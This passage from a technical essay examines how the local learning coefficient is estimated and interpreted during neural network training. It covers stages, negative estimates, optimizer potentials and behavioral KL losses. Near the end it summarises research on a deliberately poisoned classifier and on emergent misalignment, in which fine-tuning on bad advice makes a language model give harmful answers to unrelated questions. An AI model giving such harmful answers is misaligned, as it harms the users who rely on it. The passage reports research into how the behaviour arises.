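Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models. In three of the five, LM5 split into further stages, but the researchers draw no conclusion from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. The replication makes it unlikely that the stages arose by chance in one run. It can't rule out an effect of the training procedure, because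 a bend in the curve caused by the learning-rate schedule would also recur under every seed.

The decline of the estimate in LR3 and LR4 is perhaps the best evidence that the estimator responds specifically to degeneracy. When a normalization weight goes to zero, the model stops using the signal it multiplies, and many other parameters no longer affect the output. The loss landscape should therefore become more degenerate and the estimate should fall, as it does. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the decline.

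The analogy with Bayesian learning does not predict such declines, since a typical Bayesian transition raises the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages in which the coefficient falls is an open problem.

### What the agreement supports

In an appendix, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theory. They find the estimator's success near a minimum unsurprising, given the results on linear networks. Far from any minimum, they would expect the chains to move in directions where the loss decreases, so they find it "a priori quite surprising" that the procedure works at all. They report stable estimates when localization is strong enough and suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of a different potential, but they leave the explanation to future work.

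The quadratic formula partly explains why estimates can be stable and positive away from a minimum. In a large model, the curvature term can outweigh the slope term while the model is still improving. The estimate then changes smoothly as long as the curvature and the gradient do, so one would expect stable, positive estimates on many slopes.

The match with known structure is stronger evidence, but only that the curve contains information about the model's development. It can't show that the estimates equal the LLC, because many other quantities would have plateaus in the same places. If some quantity q(t) measures the model's complexity at step t, and the estimate is a function f of q with f′ positive, then the slope of the estimate is f′(q)·q′(t), which is zero exactly when q′(t) is zero. The plateaus, peaks and troughs would therefore fall at the same steps if the estimate were q, its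 square root or a thousand times q.

A plateau can also occur while the landscape is changing considerably. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 directions of curvature 1, at τ = 21.7 and γ = 100, another 100 such directions would raise the estimate by about 9, and an increase in the gradient norm from 1 to about 1.9 would lower it by the same amount. If both changes happened together, the curve would stay level. Hoogland and colleagues interpret plateaus as brief moments of stability around a minimum, and that interpretation requires a separate check that the gradient is small.

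The number of stages also depends on choices made in the analysis. Hoogland and colleagues list the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to take the slope with respect to t or log t. These choices affect some boundaries more than others. For a given smooth curve, the slope with respect to log t is t times the slope with respect to t, so both slopes put the peaks and troughs at the same steps. The boundary at 40,000 steps in the regression model is a peak. The estimate falls on both sides of the boundary at 126,000 steps, so that boundary is only a flatter stretch in a long decline and could move or disappear with a different tolerance.

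There is also some risk that Hoogland and colleagues found matches because they were looking for them. They first divided training into stages and then searched for changes in each, using many measures. A long stage in a model that is learning quickly will nearly always contain some change. However, they report the two stages in which they found nothing, and earlier research had already made induction heads an obvious candidate. A stricter test would fix the measures in advance and compare the stage boundaries with ones placed at random along the logarithmic time axis. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, present the two models as case studies, and say that future work should try to establish a causal connection.

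### Negative estimates and the settings that remove them

Published curves are stable partly because of how researchers choose the sampler's settings. Hoogland and colleagues tuned theirs on final checkpoints and then checked some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the chains diverge nearer the beginning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* warns against letting the sampler spend much of its time at better performance than the checkpoint, since the sampler is then in effect training the model. It recommends choosing settings that avoid this. That makes sense for measuring a nearby minimum, but it removes the clearest sign that the checkpoint is not itself a minimum.

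Barajas-Solano trained small networks to solve a heat equation and estimated the LLC every 10,000 iterations. Early estimates could be small or negative, and he warns against reading them as low complexity. Later estimates were about 9.5 for every batch size and learning rate he tried, although the networks have thousands of parameters and the runs ended at very different weights. He takes the agreement to mean that all the runs reached the same very flat region.

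A negative estimate can be interpreted as a sign of a slope only if the sampling chain has converged. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) restricted the sampler to parts of a trained network. It obtained a steady estimate of 147 for a whole block of layers but a negative one for a single inactive unit, and found no sampler setting that corrected the negative estimate. The chains restricted to the single unit did not converge, so the negative value is weak evidence of a slope.

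Positive estimates need the same care, as Barajas-Solano's settings show. His loss is the average squared error in the equation divided by 2σ², where σ is a noise level he had to choose. He rejected σ = 0.01 because it often gave negative estimates, and settled on σ = 1. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the loss by 10,000, which affects the estimate exactly as multiplying τ by 10,000 would, making it far more sensitive to any remaining slope.

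With his 256 evaluation points, τ is about 46, and one of the trained networks had an average squared error of 0.0000185. Since an estimate can't fall below −τ times the checkpoint's loss, the lowest possible value for that network was about −0.0004 with σ = 1 and about −4.3 with σ = 0.01. He used σ = 1, so the final estimates could not have been noticeably negative even if the networks were still on a slope.

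The same arithmetic gives another possible explanation for the agreement between runs. An estimate of 9.5 at τ = 46 means that the sampled networks had an average squared error of about 0.41, roughly 20,000 times that of the trained network. At that scale, the estimate describes a wide region around the checkpoint, so small differences between the final networks would hardly affect it.

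## The view that the estimate belongs to a potential set by the optimizer

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the checkpoint is a critical point of some potential other than the loss. A potential is a function that a system tends to descend, as plain gradient descent descends the loss. The conjecture would explain how a plateau could be a real moment of stability even though the loss gradient is not zero. They suggest that training might hold the model in a "stably evolving equilibrium", an idea they connect with the biologist C. H. Waddington's work on development. They do not identify the potential.

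A potential with a critical point at the checkpoint w₀ always exists. If the loss L has gradient g at w₀, the tilted loss L(w) − g·(w − w₀) has a critical point there. This works for any loss at any point, so the existence of such a potential tells us nothing about training. The conjecture is informative only if the potential follows from the training procedure. It also needs a reason why an estimator that uses the ordinary loss for both sampling and averaging would return the learning coefficient of a different function. The Gaussian penalty does not provide one, because its gradient at w₀ is zero and adding it does not make the checkpoint critical.

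In the quadratic model, running the estimator on the tilted loss would give only the curvature term. Whenever the slope term is small, the ordinary estimate is close to this value, but it is equally close to the estimate for any potential with the same second derivatives at w₀. The potential therefore can't be identified from numerical agreement at one checkpoint.

### Weight decay added to the loss

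The simplest candidate is the loss with a weight penalty included:

U(w) = L(w) + (ω/2)·‖w‖²

A checkpoint is a critical point of U if ∇L(w₀) = −ωw₀. Take a model with two weights and the loss L = (w₁w₂ − 1)². Its minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The loss is quadratic across the curve and flat along it, so the LLC is 1/2. Setting the derivatives of U to zero gives

2(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂ + ωw₁ = 0 and 2(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₁ + ωw₂ = 0

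For ω between 0 and 2, U has two isolated minima, at the points where w₁ = w₂ and w₁w₂ = 1 − ω/2. At each minimum, U has curvature 4 − 2ω across the old valley and 2ω along it. Both curvatures are positive, so the LLC of U is 1.

The ordinary estimator does not return this value. With ω = 0.1, the minimum of U is at w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.975, where the plain loss is 0.0025. A weakly localized chain that samples with L moves into the valley, where the average loss is about 1/(2τ). The estimate is therefore about ½ − 0.0025·τ, which is 0.45 at τ = 21.7 and −2 at τ = 1,000. It is close to the LLC of the plain loss in the nearby valley at the smaller τ, and it does not approach 1 at any τ. The conjecture therefore fails for this potential, even though the checkpoint is an exact minimum of U.

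The LLC of U would also be a poor guide to a model's structure. A weight that has no effect on L has curvature ω in U, so it contributes 1/2 like any other. The penalty also removes most symmetries. The scores in a simple attention head depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. If the query and key vectors have length 64 and both matrices have full rank, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them doesn't change the loss, which gives 4,096 independent directions along which L is constant. Only rotations always preserve the norm of the weights, and they account for 2,016 of these directions. The other 2,080 are curved in U, so they add 1,040 to the LLC for each head.

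This would remove the most persuasive result for the estimator, which is that the estimate fell in the regression transformer as parameters stopped affecting the output. Under U, those parameters would still contribute fully to the coefficient, so their loss of influence would not lower it.

A defender of the conjecture can reply that weight decay acts as a Bayesian prior, which the theory already allows for. A Gaussian prior with precision κ (the inverse of its variance) multiplies the weight of each parameter in the posterior, giving

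exp( −n·Lₙ(w) − (κ/2)·‖w‖² ) = exp( −n·[ Lₙ(w) + (κ/2n)·‖w‖² ] )

The prior is therefore equivalent to a penalty with ω = κ/n, which shrinks as n grows. Hoogland and colleagues note that the prior adds only a constant to the free energy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* agrees, but adds that such constants can matter when n is small and that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a Bayesian transition. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* follows the same convention. Although its analysis of small networks that learn modular addition includes a squared-norm penalty in the training loss, it defines the LLC by the population loss and uses the prior only to weight the volume. A smooth positive prior changes the constant c in the volume law but not λ.

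In the two-weight example, the penalty affects how the volume scales only at small tolerances. With ω = 0.001, moving along the valley from (1, 1) to about (1.65, 0.61) raises U by only 0.0005. At tolerances well above 0.0005, this stretch of the valley is effectively flat and the volume shrinks with exponent 1/2. The exponent becomes 1 only at much smaller tolerances. At τ = 21.7, a sampler using U would explore excess losses of about 0.02, where the penalty has little effect. At the theoretical τ of about 72,000, it would explore excess losses near 0.00001, where the penalty confines it.

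The reply has two weaknesses. First, the theorem assumes a prior that stays the same as n grows, which would require reducing the decay coefficient in proportion to 1/n, and developers do not normally do this. A fixed ω of 0.001 corresponds to a prior precision of 1,000 after a million samples and of a million after a billion. Second, if the plain loss defines the LLC again, the checkpoint is again not a minimum.

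There is a way to use the penalty without counting it. One could let the sampler draw from U, with the usual localization, and still average the plain loss. If the checkpoint satisfies ∇L = −ωw₀, the draws center on it in the quadratic model. When curvature and slope are measured along the same axis, the contribution of a direction with curvature h is

½ · τh / (τ(h + ω) + γ)

The slope term is gone, and a flat direction contributes nothing, as it should. Weight decay here slightly strengthens the localization.

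The correction would be tiny for moderate values of ω. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* reports weight norms from 70 to 77 in its networks. In a network with a weight norm of 70, a penalty with ω = 0.001 would balance a loss gradient of norm 0.07. At τ = 21.7 and γ = 100, such a gradient lowers the estimate by at most 0.023 if no curvature is negative. A strongly negative estimate at these settings must have another cause.

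### Where AdamW comes to rest

AdamW's separate weight decay gives it different resting points. Its update for each weight is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η·[ mᵢ/(√vᵢ + δ) + ζwᵢ ]

where mᵢ and vᵢ are the running averages of the gradient and of its square, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If there is no mini-batch noise and the weights have stopped moving, mᵢ equals the gradient gᵢ and √vᵢ equals |gᵢ|. The condition for rest is then

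gᵢ/(|gᵢ| + δ) = −ζwᵢ

The left side is close to 1 or −1 unless gᵢ is about as small as δ. Each weight therefore has either almost no gradient or a magnitude close to 1/ζ. These are the conditions for a critical point of L when every weight must stay between −1/ζ and 1/ζ. With the typical ζ of 0.1, the limits are ±10, and few weights in a language model come close to them. So without noise, AdamW would come to rest almost exactly at a critical point of the plain loss.

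With mini-batches, the noise in the gradient usually dominates vᵢ. Let σᵢ be the typical size of the noisy gradient for weight i. The average movement is then zero when

gᵢ ≈ −ζσᵢwᵢ

so each weight has its own effective decay coefficient, ζσᵢ. If the σᵢ were constants, this would be the condition for a critical point of L + (ζ/2)·Σσᵢwᵢ². However, the size of the gradient noise at one weight generally depends on the others. The quantities gᵢ + ζσᵢwᵢ are the derivatives of a single function only if the derivative of the ith with respect to wⱼ equals the derivative of the jth with respect to wᵢ. The parts that come from L always match. The decay parts match only if

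wᵢ·∂σᵢ/∂wⱼ = wⱼ·∂σⱼ/∂wᵢ

and nothing in training enforces this. For example, if σ₁ = 1 + w₂ and σ₂ = 1, the two mixed derivatives differ by ζw₁, so no such function exists.

One can still freeze every σᵢ at its value for a given checkpoint and obtain a potential with a critical point there. This is close to being literally an evolving equilibrium, but each checkpoint then has its own potential, so a change in the coefficient between two checkpoints could come from a change in the model or in the σᵢ.

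Weights that feed into a normalization layer are a harder case. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. It can't balance a decay that points straight along that vector, and the loss plus a squared penalty has no critical point except at zero, where the loss is usually undefined. The norm can nevertheless settle. If u is the optimizer's update before multiplication by η, and u is perpendicular to w, one step changes the squared norm by approximately

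−2ηζ·‖w‖² + η²·‖u‖²

The two parts cancel when ‖w‖² = η‖u‖²/(2ζ). For AdamW this condition is only approximate, because dividing each gradient component by its own scale changes the update's direction. When the parts cancel, the norm of w stays steady while its direction keeps changing. This is an equilibrium of training but not a critical point of the penalized loss.

### Gradient noise

Mini-batch noise might create an effective potential. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material, because the weights of the networks they trained moved quickly at first and later spread more slowly than ordinary random motion predicts. They derive a steady state with density proportional to exp(−T·L(w)) in a region where a single constant can summarize the noise. The constant T is large when the noise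 is weak. They relate this density to a Bayesian posterior reweighted by accessibility, meaning how easily training can reach a region.

The potential in this steady state is the ordinary loss. This kind of noise spreads the checkpoints around a minimum without moving the minimum, so it does not produce the potential proposed in the conjecture. It does suggest another explanation for the estimates, which is that the checkpoint is a typical sample from around a minimum.

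Suppose that a minimum has LLC λ and that the volume law holds with multiplicity 1. A checkpoint drawn from exp(−T·L) has an expected loss of λ/T above the minimum. A weakly localized chain that settles in the same basin has an expected loss of λ/τ above it. The estimator subtracts the first from the second and multiplies by τ, so on average

λ̂ ≈ λ·(1 − τ/T)

When T is ten times τ, the average estimate is 90 percent of the LLC. It is zero when T equals τ and −λ when T is half of τ. The estimates would rank checkpoints correctly as long as T stayed fixed and above τ. This is a second reason, besides shorter chains, for the small τ that Hoogland and colleagues chose. Because the estimate depends on T, a change in the training noise, for instance through the learning rate, can move the estimate while λ stays the same.

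Hennick and De Baerdemacker make strong assumptions to obtain the steady state, namely large batches, long training, a nearby critical point and locally constant diffusion. They say the gradient can dominate the motion early in training. A language model whose loss is still falling steadily does not meet these assumptions.

Noise whose strength varies from place to place can move the equilibrium. Consider one weight trained with a small learning rate, and let q(w) be the variance of its mini-batch gradient. In the diffusion approximation, the steady density peaks where

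L′(w) = −(η/2)·q′(w)

which is a critical point of L + (η/2)·q. The weight settles slightly towards the side with less noise, and the loss gradient there is not zero. This is a true effective potential that follows from the training procedure. With many weights it need not exist, because uneven noise can keep the weights circulating. Even where it exists, the ordinary estimator contains no term for q.

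### Oscillation and central flows

Gradient descent can also fail to settle at a minimum without any noise. On the loss ½hx², one step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, x changes sign and moves further from the minimum at every step. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studies this in neural networks, where the largest curvature, called the sharpness, tends to rise until it reaches this threshold. In one image model trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose, but then the sharpness fell below the threshold and the oscillation died down. This cycle, called the edge of stability, repeated for the rest of training.

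The sharpness falls because the gradient changes across the oscillation. Averaged over both sides of the valley, it contains an extra term that pushes towards lower curvature. Cohen and colleagues use this to derive a central flow, an equation for the time-averaged path w̄. With one oscillating direction it is

dw̄/dt = −η·[ ∇L(w̄) + (σ²/2)·∇S(w̄) ]

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the mean squared size of the oscillation. The averaged path can rest where ∇L = −(σ²/2)·∇S. At such a point the loss still has a slope, and the push towards lower sharpness balances it. Of all the candidates, this is the closest to what the conjecture describes.

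If σ² were fixed, the potential would be L + (σ²/2)·S, but σ² takes whatever value keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/η. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes the central flow as gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, with the oscillation supplying the force that keeps the path inside. A resting point on the boundary is then a minimum of L among the parameters in that region.

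The volume law can be applied to such a constrained minimum. The loss rises in proportion to the distance inward from the boundary, so the region with loss within ε of the minimum extends a distance proportional to ε. That direction contributes 1 to the exponent, twice as much as a quadratic direction. SGLD has no such boundary, so its draws can cross to the side where the loss is lower, which reduces the estimate. A slope at the boundary therefore raises the coefficient of the constrained problem but lowers the ordinary estimate, so the estimator can't be returning that coefficient.

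A more basic difficulty is that a model in training is usually still moving, even on average. Cohen and colleagues find that the loss along the central flow keeps falling while the measured loss goes up and down. Oscillation accounts for part of the gradient at a checkpoint, and the rest reflects the model's continuing progress.

*Rod Flow* (2026), an earlier paper by Regis and Chewi, gives an example in which the step size has a large effect on where training ends but no effect on the LLC. The loss is √(1 + x²y²), whose minima lie along the two axes. At a point (x, 0), the curvature in the y direction is x². With η = 0.5, gradient descent can settle stably only where |x| is at most 2, and from a sharper minimum it bounces until the curvature falls to the threshold of 4. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, converges to a minimum regardless of its sharpness. Every minimum except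 the origin has one quadratic and one flat direction, so its LLC is 1/2.

Regis and Chewi also discuss a function for which oscillating parameters are exactly critical. This is the edge coupling, which another researcher, Litman, introduced in 2026. It takes two parameter settings:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Its critical points are the fixed points of gradient descent and the pairs of points between which gradient descent alternates forever. Each member of such a pair can have a large loss gradient. Yet the LLC of the edge coupling is not defined at these points, because the stable ones are not minima. For L = ½hx², with midpoint x̄ and half-distance r between the two points, half the coupling equals

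½h·x̄² + (h/2 − 1/η)·r²

When h is below 2/η, the ordinary stable case, this is a minimum in x̄ but a maximum in r, whereas the volume law requires a minimum in both.

Holding the separation between the two points fixed avoids this problem. The average of the losses at the two points is then an ordinary function of the midpoint, and it can have a minimum with an LLC. A researcher could estimate this LLC by evaluating the loss at both points for every draw, whereas the existing estimator evaluates it at only one.

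These results are at most suggestive for language models. Cohen and colleagues analyze full-batch training and leave a mini-batch version as an open problem. Regis and Chewi extend the flows to momentum methods and Adam, and track AdamW on a small network with learning rate η = 0.00001 and weight decay ζ = 10. These settings shrink each weight by 0.01 percent per step, the same as a learning rate of 0.001 with ζ = 0.1. Their flows followed the actual path more closely than a flow without oscillations.

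### Preconditioning the sampler

Since Adam rescales the gradient of each weight, a sampler that rescales in the same way might seem to explore the landscape as the optimizer experiences it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* uses such a sampler, preconditioned SGLD. Write Φ for the localized potential τL(w) + (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖², and G for a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors. The update is

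wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (s/2)·G∇Φ(wₜ) + √(sG)·ξₜ

If G is constant and the steps are small, the chain settles to density exp(−Φ), as it would without G. Preconditioning then changes only how fast the chain explores each direction. It does not make the checkpoint a critical point, because G∇L is zero only where ∇L is zero.

The target does change if G varies with position and the update doesn't correct for this. In one dimension, the chain converges to exp(−Φ)/G, and adding (s/2)·G′ to each step restores exp(−Φ). Adaptive samplers usually make G small where recent gradients have been large, so without the correction they draw too often from steep regions. Updating G slowly reduces this error, and freezing G after the initial steps removes it. Scaling the gradient but not the noise is a different mistake. When the coordinates are independent, it multiplies τ and γ for each coordinate by that coordinate's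 entry in G, so the sampler uses a different temperature for each weight.

Before a chain settles, its path affects the estimate even with a constant G. The short-chain approximation becomes

½·τ·s·k·( tr(GH) − τ·gᵀGg )

at step k, where H is the Hessian and g the full gradient. This gives more weight to the directions that G speeds up. The matter is practical for *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning*, whose chains had 6,000 steps with τ = 1,000, γ = 200 and a step size of 0.000001. Without preconditioning, one settling time in a flat direction would be 10,000 steps. Whether those chains reached equilibrium in flat directions therefore depends on the size of G.

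Preconditioning the optimizer, by contrast, changes which checkpoint the researcher measures. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) trained small image classifiers with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a smoothed Fisher information matrix. The Fisher information describes how fast a model's predictions change as its parameters move. The natural-gradient models had higher LLC estimates and higher Hessian traces. More smoothing, which makes the method more like ordinary gradient descent, lowered the estimates.

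They also trained a model by ordinary gradient descent until the estimate leveled off, then continued training it separately with natural and ordinary gradient descent. The estimate often rose under natural gradient descent, while it stayed steady or rose more slowly under ordinary descent. In one run they multiplied the learning rate for ordinary descent by 100 after the split, and the estimate did not rise, though the loss dropped sharply.

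The two methods have the same critical points, because an invertible matrix can't turn a non-zero gradient into zero. The estimates could therefore differ without a change of potential, since the optimizers can reach different places in the same landscape. Saghir and colleagues suppose this when they say that natural gradient descent steers away from degenerate minima. Their comparison does not separate the effect of slope from that of curvature, so part of the difference could also come from how close each model was to a critical point.

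### Estimating with a different objective

A researcher can also choose the potential explicitly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* does this with networks that steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in a grid. The loss is the regret, which is how far the expected reward falls short of the best possible. During training, the cheese appears at a random location in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The discount rate sets how much a delay reduces the reward.

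The argument for using other values of these numbers in the estimator is that the set of optimal policies and the sets of policies that define the intermediate stages are the same for all values strictly between 0 and 1. A model that is optimal under one setting is therefore optimal under the others, so models trained with different settings can be compared by estimating their learning coefficients with one fixed loss.

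One experiment goes beyond that range by setting α to 0 in the estimator, so only episodes with the cheese in the corner count. In a middle stage of training, the mouse heads for the corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way. In the final stage, it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. Both behaviors are optimal when the cheese is always in the corner, so they have the same regret at α = 0. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope rapidly at the transition between them.

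The middle-stage policy is suboptimal for the training objective but optimal for the objective used in the estimator, so it is a clear case of a checkpoint that minimizes a potential other than its training loss. The result also suggests that the estimate can reflect a change in the parameters that is not visible in the chosen loss. The evidence here is weaker than for the main results because the estimates at α = 0 varied much more within stages and between runs. Better sampler settings might reduce this variation, according to the paper.

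The experiment does not support the conjecture itself, because the researchers used the new objective in both the sampler and the average. The conjecture requires the ordinary training loss to yield the coefficient of a potential that nobody has supplied.

### What would confirm the conjecture

A test would have to fix the potential before looking at the estimates, using only the training settings and quantities measured during the run. For ordinary gradient descent with a weight penalty, one would first check whether ‖∇L + ωw‖ is much smaller than ‖∇L‖ at the checkpoint. For AdamW, one would first check whether gᵢ + ζσᵢwᵢ is close to zero for most weights, with gᵢ measured over enough data to average out the noise. For an oscillating run, one could measure the gradient at the midpoint of two consecutive steps. If most of the gradient remains there, the model is still descending and the proposed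 equilibrium does not exist.

If the gradient of the candidate potential vanishes, the next step is to run the estimator with that potential in both the sampler and the average, and compare the result with the ordinary estimate. The two estimates should agree over a wide range of τ and γ. Agreement only at small τ or strong localization would be weak evidence, because the slope has the least effect there.

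The strongest evidence would come from a model in which the plain loss and the candidate potential have different known coefficients. Deep linear networks trained with weight decay are a natural choice, because a formula exists for the plain loss and the symmetries that the penalty removes can be counted. The two-weight loss is the smallest example, with coefficients of 1/2 and 1, and its ordinary estimate follows the plain loss. Supporting the conjecture would require a training procedure and a potential for which the estimate follows the potential instead.

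## The proposal to measure distance from the checkpoint's own predictions

Under the conjecture about the optimizer, the estimator still uses the training loss, and the task is to find a potential that would explain the result. Bushnaq, Mendel and their co-authors instead propose using a loss that has its minimum at the checkpoint by construction, for both sampling and averaging. This loss is only for measuring the landscape around a finished or unfinished model, not for training.

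### A loss with its minimum at the checkpoint

The behavioral loss of Bushnaq and colleagues is

L_B(w) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f_w(x) − f_w₀(x)‖²

where f_w(x) is the output of the network with parameters w on input x, and the sum runs over the n training inputs. The labels do not appear in it. L_B is zero at w₀ and never negative, so w₀ is a global minimum even where the training loss is steep.

The proposal aimed to count the ways of changing a network's parameters without changing its function. The ordinary LLC is poorly suited to this because it requires a local minimum, which a partly trained network has not reached. Also, if the network does not fit its data perfectly, the LLC can treat different functions as equivalent because they have the same average loss.

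A model with one weight illustrates how the behavioral loss removes the slope at a checkpoint. The model outputs its weight w on a single input with label 1, and the checkpoint is at w₀ = 0.7. The training loss (w − 1)² has slope −0.6 and curvature 2 there, while the behavioral loss (w − 0.7)² has the same curvature and no slope. At τ = 21.7 with weak localization, the estimator returns −1.45 with the training loss and 0.50 with the behavioral loss. With stronger localization (γ = 100), it returns −0.85 and 0.15.

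For the other fault, suppose that one weight w sets the outputs on two inputs to cos w and sin w, and that both labels are 0. The average training loss is ½(cos²w + sin²w), which is 1/2 for every w, so the LLC is 0. But changing w moves error from one input to the other, so each small change gives a different function. Around w₀ = 0, the behavioral loss is 1 − cos w, or about w²/2, and its LLC is 1/2.

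Bushnaq and colleagues state that the behavioral LLC, λ_B, is always at least as large as the training-loss LLC, because matching the checkpoint's outputs on every input is stricter than matching its average loss. The argument works if, near a minimum w₀ of the training loss, the excess training loss is at most some constant C times L_B. Every parameter with L_B below ε then has an excess training loss below Cε, so the behavioral volume at tolerance ε is at most the training-loss volume at tolerance Cε, and λ_B cannot be the smaller exponent. A checkpoint that fits every label exactly meets this condition, because the two losses are then identical.

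The inequality can fail when some error remains. Let the output be u² and the label −1, so the best weight is u = 0. The training loss (u² + 1)² exceeds its minimum by 2u² + u⁴, which gives an LLC of 1/2. The behavioral loss is u⁴, which gives 1/4. Both losses are minimized only at u = 0, but the LLC also depends on how fast the loss rises around that point. Since a language model never matches its data exactly, we can't assume that its behavioral LLC is the larger of the two.

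### The version for language models

Bushnaq and colleagues call the squared distance an arbitrary choice. Any measure would do if it is never negative and is zero only when the outputs agree, and for language models they suggest the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This compares two probability distributions by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over draws from one of them. If p₀ is the checkpoint's distribution over next tokens and p_w is the perturbed model's, the loss is

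L_KL(w) = average over contexts x of Σ_y p₀(y|x) · log[ p₀(y|x) / p_w(y|x) ]

The contexts still come from real text, but the tokens that actually followed them play no part.

The gradient of L_KL is minus the sum of p₀·∇log p_w over all tokens. At the checkpoint w₀, this sum equals the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. For a small displacement δ, the loss is approximately ½·δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log p·(∇log p)ᵀ over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. F has no negative eigenvalues, so the change of loss also removes the negative curvature that can make an estimate negative at a saddle. The estimator becomes τ·E[L_KL], with no baseline to subtract, and it cannot be negative.

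A short calculation shows what separates this loss from the ordinary one. If q is the true distribution of next tokens, then

L(w) − L(w₀) = L_KL(w) + average over contexts of Σ_y [ q(y|x) − p₀(y|x) ] · log[ p₀(y|x) / p_w(y|x) ]

The last part depends on the difference between the data and the checkpoint's predictions, and it accounts for all of the training loss's slope and any negative curvature. For example, a context might have two possible next tokens, in a model whose only weight is the log-odds of one of them. If the checkpoint gives that token a probability of 0.5 but it follows 70 percent of the time in the data, the training loss has a slope of −0.2 at the checkpoint, and both the training loss and the behavioral loss have a curvature of 0.25. If the token followed 99 percent of the time, the slope would be −0.49 and the behavioral loss would be the same.

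### Volumes of similar behavior during training

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the same divergence to estimate a volume at a fixed tolerance instead of a scaling exponent. Their "local volume" is the volume of the region that can be reached from a network in a straight line while a chosen cost function stays below the tolerance. They measure this volume under the distribution of initial weights, so it equals the probability that a random initialization would land in the region. For the trained language model Pythia 31M, with a tolerance of 0.01 on the KL divergence, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

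They define one kind of neighborhood by the loss on labeled data and another by the KL divergence. The KL neighborhood is more compact and needs no labels, and the KL divergence is lowest at its center. The loss neighborhood is more directly connected to training. They measure only KL neighborhoods, so they compare the two by argument, not numerically. They expect KL volumes to be a good proxy because the Hessian of the training loss is closely related to the Fisher information. This expectation is least certain early in training, when the model's predictions are furthest from the data.

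The method estimates a volume by picking a random direction and searching for the distance at which the KL divergence reaches the tolerance. It raises this distance to the power d, the number of parameters, and averages over directions. Most random directions miss the long, flat parts of the region, so the estimate is usually far too low. Using Adam's running average of squared gradients to skew the sampling towards flatter directions raises the estimate considerably.

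On checkpoints of Pythia 31M, with the divergence measured over about 11,000 tokens, the volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly for the rest of training. This is consistent with the model's function becoming more specific as it learns. The smooth decline shows no stage boundaries like those Hoogland and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different models as well as different measures.

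Scherlis and Belrose ran a more demanding test on an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding poor performance on a separate set of images, so that it fit its ordinary training data but generalized worse. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, about when the losses on the validation and poison images diverged sharply. This is evidence that a measure that doesn't use labels can detect a difference in generalization, though the difference here came from deliberate damage.

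Their results across tolerances are harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues had proposed a learning coefficient at a finite tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε · (d/dε) log V(ε)

which is the slope of log volume against log tolerance. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found a slope consistent with d/2, the value for a model with no degeneracy at all. They suggest that KL is less degenerate than the training loss, or that the distribution of initial weights limits the contribution of flat directions.

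The method is a more likely cause. Suppose the cost is x² and a second parameter y has no effect within some fixed range. The region within tolerance ε is a strip of width 2√ε, so its volume has exponent 1/2. A line at angle φ to the x-axis leaves the strip after a distance of √ε/|cos φ|, whose square is proportional to ε. Averaging that square over a sample of such lines therefore gives an exponent of 1, which is d/2, unless one of them points almost exactly along y. In millions of dimensions, random lines almost never lie within the flat directions, so the estimated slope would be near d/2 whether or not the model was degenerate.

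### A search for flat directions in a larger model

The loss has also been useful for a model that nobody expects to be at a minimum. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One possible explanation is that the loss is flat along the directions in which such fine-tuning moves the weights, so little resists the change. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter language model, before the harmful fine-tuning.

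This model is not at a minimum of next-token loss, so the training loss would have mixed the curvature with a gradient term. Nadaf saw no principled way to subtract that term, so the study used the KL loss instead. Ji and colleagues chose the same loss for Pythia-1B because it makes the checkpoint an exact minimum.

Nadaf took eight directions from the weight changes in three published misaligned models and compared them with eight random directions of matching form. He moved the weights five distances along each direction, measured the KL loss on 64 sequences of 512 tokens, and fitted a power law to the loss as a function of distance. An exponent of 2 means ordinary curvature, and a higher exponent means a flatter minimum. The median exponent was 2.001 for the fine-tuning directions and 2.002 for the random ones. The fitting procedure returned 4.00 on an artificial quartic curve, so it could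 have detected a higher exponent.

The fine-tuning directions were stiffer than the random ones. Their total curvature was 6.92 times as large, and it was concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio, which gives the effective number of directions that share the curvature, was 3.55 out of a possible 8 for the fine-tuning set and 7.12 for the random set.

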